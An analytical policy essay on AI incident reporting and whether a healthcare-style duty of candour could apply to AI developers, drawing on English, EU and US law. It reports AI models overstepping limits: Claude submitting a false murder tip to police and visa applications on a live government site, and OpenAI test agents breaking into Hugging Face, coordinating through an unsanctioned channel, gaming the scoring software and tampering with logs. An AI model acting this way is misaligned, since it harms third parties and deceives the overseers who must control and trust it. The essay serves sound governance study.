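On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was running a process in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carried them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Claude filled in the form for a real case, leaving the name and contact fields empty. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that it wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to recall someone matching the description in the area. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

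Anthropic detected the submission in late September, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The company told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). On 9 October it informed the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new federal task force on advanced AI, and published a report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The report also covered other incidents, including 20 visa applications that a model submitted through a live State Department website.

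The police objected to being notified 81 days after the tip. For most of that time, Anthropic did not know about the tip, and a reporting deadline that runs from discovery, as California's does, would not have shortened that part of the delay. Once Anthropic knew, it took roughly one to two weeks to tell the police, which is probably within California's 15 days but longer than New York's 72 hours.

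However, neither state's law would have required a report, because nobody died or was injured and Claude misled the police, not its developer. The tip is not a serious incident under the EU Act either, because it did not harm anyone's health or property or disrupt critical infrastructure.

Regulation 20 does not cover an American software company, but its three-part test can be adapted by substituting AI model testing for regulated healthcare. The tip meets the first two parts because it was unintended and occurred during testing. It does not meet the third, harm, because it was marked as spam and did not reach investigators. In healthcare, this would be called a near miss. If detectives had used the tip to question an innocent person, and that person had then suffered psychological harm for 28 days, the incident might have met the test.

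Even then it would be unclear whom to tell. Under a hospital's duty of candour, the "relevant person" is the hospital's own patient or someone acting for the patient. Anthropic had no relationship with the police, the murder victim's family or anyone who resembled the suspect. A duty of candour for AI would have to define the relevant person as someone affected by the incident, since the people affected may never have used the product.

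An AI version of section 24 of the Automated Vehicles Act would not have covered the tip either. Claude gave false information to an authority, but section 24 concerns what a company tells the government about the safety of its own product. The offence of withholding information would not apply, because no regulation or official notice required Anthropic to report a false tip.

Anthropic therefore went further than any of these laws required when it told the police, but the White House responded as though such disclosure were already compulsory. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the task force's statement in full. In it, the task force says that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this is "not optional". It also calls on Anthropic to be open with "the entities involved and the public"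 and to help anyone harmed. The statement combines reporting to government with candour towards those affected, which the three statutes do not. But it specifies no penalties, and a press statement is a weaker basis for a duty than legislation.

Within a week, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance with a much wider definition of an incident. According to Hoefer, a "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The visa applications fit this definition well, because the model was supposed to fill in a practice form and moved to the real one when the practice form failed to load. It is less clear whether the tip fits, because Claude was instructed to devise and perform tasks on real webpages. That depends on whether Anthropic had set limits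 on submitting forms.

The guidance separately defines a control near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The tip could therefore count as a full incident in Washington but a near miss by hospital standards, because the first definition depends on control of the system and the second on injury to a person. Hoefer notes that GovAI, an AI governance think tank, has also recommended extending reporting to near misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports.

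In November, the task force reportedly changed its approach and urged federal agencies to limit for 12 months the liability of companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. This account comes from Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post on a software company's website.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The more serious incident took place between 7 and 13 July 2026, the period OpenAI defined for the investigation. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, used an unsanctioned message board. The full report, by the evaluation group METR with help from Redwood Research,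 found that the agents had devised a universal cheat for the test within four hours and then worked together for days to get the scoring software to accept it.

OpenAI publicly disclosed the break-in in July. It then let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research work on its premises for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's (2026) repost of the report's opening. Their findings changed the public account. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI had said the agents' motive was to steal solutions to the test, but METR concluded in August that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Regulation 20 allows for such changes by requiring a written follow-up to the first account.

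The Decoder reported that about a week after OpenAI's disclosure, before these findings came out, METR proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and that independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the company's investigation. An investigator with access to the logs can check a developer's account in ways an injured outsider cannot.

The European Commission's AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests to Anthropic concern a separate set of incidents, disclosed by the company on 30 July, in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc,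 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. In the United States, the White House's demand for immediate disclosure applies to all AI companies, as Curi and colleagues note, but it came almost three months after the break-in.

It is disputed whether the EU Act applies. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts a model on the market. Some lawyers argue that this covers both companies' incidents, since they happened during tests. The argument is strongest for OpenAI's model, which was reportedly still internal. It would be harder to make for the Philadelphia tip, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025.

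Stanciuc writes that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exclusion in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems, but the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not intend to test its agents there. On the lawyers' reading, the Act would apply to a developer that planned a real-world trial but not to one whose model escaped from a laboratory test, which is an odd result for a law on risk, though it may be the correct reading of the text.

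Even if the Act does apply, the break-in may not meet its definition of a serious incident. It caused no reported death or injury, so the Commission would probably have to show serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. The code of practice fits better because it specifically mentions cyberattacks. If OpenAI knew of its agents' involvement by 13 July, for example, the code's five-day deadline would have fallen on 18 July.

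The part of California's definition that covers deception is the most relevant here. Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to trick the software scoring their work, including by tampering with logs, and the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. OpenAI would have had to report this within 15 days of discovery if the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer could reasonably argue either way, and the developer judges first, as a hospital does under Regulation 20. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders cannot readily check how a developer decided.

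This incident also fails Regulation 20's harm test, this time because the thresholds cover only injuries to a human body or mind, so a company's losses from an intrusion don't count, however large. The regulation's approach to incidents involving two providers would still be useful here. Hugging Face could see what the intruders did on its own systems, but OpenAI held the records of what its agents had planned and attempted. If personal data had leaked, data protection law would have made Hugging Face responsible for telling its users, and it might have needed OpenAI's records to tell them everything. Under Regulation 20's approach, OpenAI would have to give the full account.

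Section 24 would matter most for what OpenAI had told a regulator beforehand. If AI developers had to submit safety cases, and OpenAI's had stated that agents in separate test environments could not communicate, the message board would have shown the statement to be false. OpenAI would then have to rely on the due diligence defence, whatever its staff had known. SB 53's rule is milder. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it carries only civil penalties and exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

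The agents' attempts to tamper with logs would be harder to prosecute. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot commit the offence of deliberate suppression in section 24(4), and nothing suggests that an OpenAI employee intended the tampering. If the altered logs had made the company's later report to a regulator inaccurate, prosecutors would have to rely on the offence of giving false information. OpenAI's defence would then depend on how carefully it had protected its records from its own models.

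## Would a duty of candour for AI developers work?

No AI law in force in the EU, the United States or the UK requires developers to inform the people they have harmed, so nobody has tried a duty of candour on them. The closest evidence is the record of English healthcare providers under the statutory duty introduced in 2014.

### The record in healthcare

In April 2024 the government asked patients, staff and providers how well the duty was working. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings of the call for evidence on the statutory duty of candour* (2024) covers 261 responses. Only 23% of respondents said that providers correctly comply with the duty when a notifiable safety incident occurs. The figure was 39% among health and care professionals, 31% among organisations, 4% among patients and service users, and 0% among family members.

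Patients and families described impersonal template letters and missing information. One relative wrote that eight months after their father's death they still did not know who had been looking after him that night. Several respondents called the procedure a tick-box exercise. Staff wrote more about fear of blame. One professional said some colleagues felt that completing the process meant "declaring their own guilt", and passed it from person to person until they missed the deadline. Many staff were unsure when the duty applied, and only a quarter of professionals thought the harm thresholds were clear and well understood.

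These figures can't be treated as a compliance rate, because respondents chose to take part and people with a grievance had more reason to do so. The department warns against generalising from the responses to a health service with about 600 million patient contacts a year, and it suspects that many respondents confused the statutory duty with the professional one. The gap between the groups still matters for the design of a similar duty, because a regulator that relied on organisations' own accounts would probably get too favourable a picture.

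Good evidence on whether the duty has changed behaviour is hard to find. A proper test would compare how often providers told harmed patients the truth before and after 2014. The closest English study, *Openness in the NHS* (McCarthy, Dawson and Martin, 2020), used national staff and patient surveys from before and after the Francis Report. These surveys recorded perceptions of openness and experiences of raising concerns, so even a marked improvement would not prove that more patients had learned of their injuries. The duty's effects would also be hard to separate from those of the other changes that followed Francis. The Australian state of Victoria introduced a similar duty more recently, and *Benefits and challenges of implementing statutory duty of candour in Victoria, Australia* (Harrison, Adams and colleagues, 2025) examined its effects on staff and services over two years. The paper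 describes the impact of such duties as "understudied".

The duty has not prevented serious failures. The Thirlwall Inquiry investigated events at the Countess of Chester Hospital between 2015 and 2018, when the duty already applied to NHS trusts. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026), the Health Secretary told Parliament that the trust had repeatedly failed to give parents information they had a right to know about their babies, leaving them uninformed for years.

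### Weak enforcement

The CQC can prosecute a provider or issue a fixed penalty notice. HCR Law's *Duty of candour* says it issues a notice when it could prosecute but considers a notice more proportionate. It brought no prosecution for almost six years. The CQC's *Care Quality Commission prosecutes University Hospitals Plymouth NHS Trust* (2020) describes the first, against a trust that had not disclosed details of a surgical procedure or apologised after a 91-year-old woman died. Gwynne (2024), a minister, listed a total of five successful prosecutions in *Health Services*.

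| Year | Provider | Fine for breaching the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | University Hospitals Plymouth NHS Trust | £1,600 |
| 2021 | Spire Healthcare | £5,000 for four counts |
| 2022 | Premier Care (Southern) | £3,300 for two offences |
| 2023 | DM Care | No separate fine; £120,000 for unsafe care |
| 2024 | Claremont Care Services | £800, plus £24,000 for unsafe care |

The fines for lack of candour add up to £10,700. The regulation on penalties, *Offences*, caps each fine at level 4 on the standard scale, which a lawyer quoted by Health & Protection gives as £2,500 per breach. She thought the damage to a provider's reputation could matter more. About Manchester's *Manchester care provider fined after failure of duty of care to patient* describes another case, not on the minister's list, in which a nursing home did not tell a family about a resident's worsening pressure sore. The home apologised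 in February 2024, more than two years after she died, and was fined £1,125.

Fixed penalties are smaller still. In December 2025 the CQC issued one of £1,250 to Kettering General Hospital in a case that followed the death of a schoolgirl with sepsis. A CQC official quoted in GB News' *Hospital which dismissed schoolgirl with sepsis as 'diva' before death fined* said this was the amount the law allowed. The number of penalty notices is also uncertain. In 2024 the Department of Health and Social Care told Parliament that four were issued from 2014 to 2023, with none in 2019, but the CQC's *Trust fined for failures in complying with Duty of Candour regulation* announced 13 against one trust in Cornwall in October 2019.

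The CQC did not have the records to show whether penalties were few because few providers broke the rules. *Regulating the duty of candour*, a 2018 report by the charity Action against Medical Accidents (AvMA), found that the CQC did not record how many allegations of individual breaches it received. In the 2024 call for evidence, 52% of respondents thought the CQC's regulation and enforcement inadequate.

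The government has not said what it will change. The Department of Health and Social Care promised a final response in its *Duty of candour review* (2024), and a health minister said in *Mental Health Services* (Ahmed, 2025) that the government supported the review it had inherited. The charity AvMA says on its campaign page, *Duty of candour*, that it is still waiting for the outcome.

The healthcare record therefore gives AI policymakers little reason to expect a duty of candour to enforce itself. It is weaker evidence against candour itself, because England has never combined the duty with substantial penalties and a regulator that counts complaints. The AI laws already provide for much larger fines. Whether a duty to the people affected could work for AI also depends on several problems that hospitals rarely face.

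### Harm to people nobody can name

A hospital usually knows who its patient is, but an AI developer may know only that its model gave dangerous advice in some fraction of several million conversations, or that a recruitment tool marked down applicants of a certain age. Some of those affected may never have used the product, as happened with the false tip to Philadelphia police.

Patient recalls in healthcare offer a partial model for finding the people affected by an AI incident. When a provider discovers an error affecting many patients, it traces them through its records. Organisations that use AI systems often have similar records. An employer, for instance, knows whom it rejected, even if the developer does not. Where nobody can trace the people affected, or contacting them all would take disproportionate effort, the law could require a public notice. Data protection law already allows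 this for personal data breaches.

A public notice is a poor substitute for a conversation. *Patient and Family Perspectives on Statutory Duty of Candour* cites research showing that the response to harm, especially the quality of communication, most strongly shapes patients' long-term trust and recovery. A notice can at least tell people how to check whether the error affected them and whom to ask for a correction.

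Causation is a harder problem because a rejected applicant might have been rejected anyway, and the employer may be unable to tell. If the duty applied only where the error had probably changed the outcome, few applicants might hear of the error. It would be better to require disclosure whenever a system used to decide someone's case had a serious defect, and to tell that person that the effect on them was unknown. Lawmakers would also need a threshold based on the number of people affected, because otherwise a small loss to each of 100,000 people could go undisclosed.

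### Near misses

Regulation 20 does not cover near misses, which is a serious drawback for AI. For the gravest risks, such as a model escaping its developer's control or helping someone make a biological weapon, requiring disclosure only after people have been harmed could be disastrous. The false tip and the break-in at Hugging Face both fell below the healthcare threshold of harm, but regulators had good reason to want to know about them.

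The remedy is for developers to report near misses to a regulator instead of to individuals. This would avoid Francis's objection that the news would distress patients, but the Law Commissions' worry about overloading regulators would still apply. Legislators could limit the number of reports by listing the events that developers must report, such as an agent leaving its test environment or switching off monitoring. A list would also avoid the need to decide when a suspicion becomes knowledge, a question that troubled the Commissions when they rejected a continuing duty. But it would miss failures that nobody had imagined, so it would need regular revision, and the regulator would need to ask developers at set intervals about other safety concerns.

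Developers might report more freely if nobody could use the reports against them. English healthcare has a version of this protection. According to *Promoting quality improvement*, the Health and Care Act 2022 prohibits the disclosure of information gathered by the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which carries out national investigations. Supporters call this a "safe space". Beaumont argues that it conflicts with the duty of candour and that investigators have to balance the two. When the protection was still a proposal, Quick (2022) opposed it altogether in *Duties of Candour in Healthcare*, arguing that nobody has a stronger claim to the truth than the people harmed.

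Quick's objection is much weaker for a near miss, since nobody has been harmed, but it applies again if an injury follows. Suppose a developer reports in March that an agent got round an access control during testing, and in June an agent does the same thing at a hospital and deletes patients' medication records. Patients who then received the wrong drugs would reasonably want to know about the March incident. The law could let them see the facts while preventing anyone from using the act of reporting as evidence of fault. That would keep most of the incentive to report without hiding from the victims that the developer had been warned.

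### Facts divided between companies

The company that runs an AI product and the company that built the model inside it may each have only part of the information needed to explain an incident. Suppose a council uses a chatbot to advise residents on benefits. The model's developer updates it, and the chatbot starts telling eligible people not to apply. The council has the residents' names and conversations, while the developer knows what changed in the model and whether other customers had the same problem.

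The CQC makes the provider where an incident happened responsible for notification. That rule works for a missed fracture at a single surgery, but the chatbot's error arguably happened at both companies. A law could hold both responsible, as the CQC does when several providers contribute to a harm, but each might then wait for the other to act. Staff who responded to the call for evidence described notifications being passed from person to person even within one organisation.

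An AI law could avoid this by making the deployer, here the council, responsible for telling the people affected, and by giving the developer a fixed deadline to supply the facts the deployer needs. A developer that serves the public directly would have both duties. The law would have to override contracts, since a large developer could otherwise insist on confidentiality terms that a small customer lacked the bargaining power to refuse.

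The arrangement does not work for models whose weights anyone can download, because their developers may not know who is using them and usually have no record of what happened. The deployer would have to tell people that something went wrong without being able to explain why, and the developer could do little more than publish a warning once it learned of a defect.

### Secrets and selective disclosure

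Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some details private. A full account of how an agent broke out of its test environment might help attackers repeat the method, and an explanation of a model's error might reveal how the company trained the model. But people harmed by an AI system seldom need these details. A woman who lost her benefits, for example, needs to know that the system gave a wrong answer, what it said and how to get the decision reversed.

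Regulation 20's two-stage account would help because a developer could tell people promptly what had happened to them, then explain a security flaw after repairing it. The regulator would receive the technical details at once, through a confidential channel. The Hillsborough Law's planned "secure process" for the intelligence services applies the same principle to far more sensitive information.

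Confidentiality also makes it easier to mislead by omission. In October 2026 METR, the evaluation group that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing aims their developers had not intended) was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

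METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could have reached the right overall conclusion but with too much confidence in the monitoring. This does not show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, and it may have had good reasons to withhold the examples. But a rule against false statements would not catch the problem if everything published was true.

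The reasonable-observer test in section 24 of the Automated Vehicles Act comes closer, because it covers misleading as well as false information. A similar test for AI would give companies a reason to consider what their omissions imply. A second remedy is to let an independent reviewer see the full report and require the reviewer to say publicly whether the omissions change the overall impression, as METR did. The reviewer would need a legal right of access, or companies with the most to hide could decline the review.

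### Lawsuits and penalties

A candid explanation can help an injured person sue, and Regulation 20 does not stop a claimant from relying on it. AI companies have more to fear from such explanations than hospitals do, because one admission about a defective model could support thousands of claims.

However, openness does not necessarily increase the cost of claims. Quick cites American hospital programmes that disclose errors to patients and try to resolve cases early. Studies found that honesty in these programmes did not lead to higher liability costs, and may have reduced them where hospitals also offered compensation without waiting for a claim. The CQC likewise tells providers that the lack of a timely apology often pushes people into legal action. Quick calls the relationship between candour, litigation and cost "poorly understood", and the American results may not apply to AI, because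 those hospitals dealt with patients one at a time and the best results depended on paying compensation as well as telling the truth.

Legislators could reduce the risk by providing that a notification is not, in itself, an admission of liability, as Francis recommended for healthcare. Claimants could still obtain the company's logs and test results to prove their case. A general immunity from claims would go much further, because injured people would lose their right to compensation from the company in exchange for its disclosure.

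Criminal penalties raise a similar worry, that frightened people hide things. But removing the criminal penalties for breaching Regulation 20 would probably do little to make staff more candid. *Investigation of the critical factors required to improve the disclosure and discussion*, a plan for a study of NHS maternity services, lists fear of professional investigation, loss of reputation and blame among the common deterrents to openness in the UK. The penalties are very small and fall on the provider, so they cannot explain much of this fear.

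What the law punishes matters more. An honest report makes prosecution more likely if the accident itself is the crime, but helps a company avoid prosecution if the crime is concealing the accident. The Law Commissions chose to target concealment for self-driving companies. An AI law could do the same, with a due diligence defence for honest mistakes and heavier penalties for destroying evidence, but it would have to leave room for accountability elsewhere. Bevan Brittan's *Has the NHS “Just Culture” Pendulum Swung Too Far?* (2026) draws from the Thirlwall report a concern that the NHS has at times become so anxious to avoid blame that it hesitates to hold individuals responsible.

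Heavy penalties could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. If the duty begins only when a company becomes aware of an incident, a company could avoid it by keeping poor records. Anthropic took more than two months to detect the false tip, and a developer with weaker monitoring might never have found it. A duty of candour for AI would therefore need a companion duty to keep logs and check them.

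### Staff who speak up

An organisation can be candid only about what its staff are willing to report. Some respondents to the English call for evidence described staff who tried to follow the process without support from senior managers and feared they would not be protected if seen as whistleblowers. Doctors and nurses at least have a professional duty that their employer cannot waive, whereas AI researchers have no professional regulator to appeal to.

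The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 show how hard such cases are to judge from outside. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

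Both sides in the OpenAI dispute could be describing the same conversations. A company may reasonably restrict how employees share sensitive material, but the same restriction can stop an outside evaluator from learning what it needs to know. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but private evaluators such as METR are not on that list. A duty of candour for AI could add approved evaluators, specify how staff may send them confidential material, and override any contract that forbids it. A similar dispute would then depend on whether the researchers had followed a public rule, which a court could decide, rather than on a company policy that outsiders cannot see.
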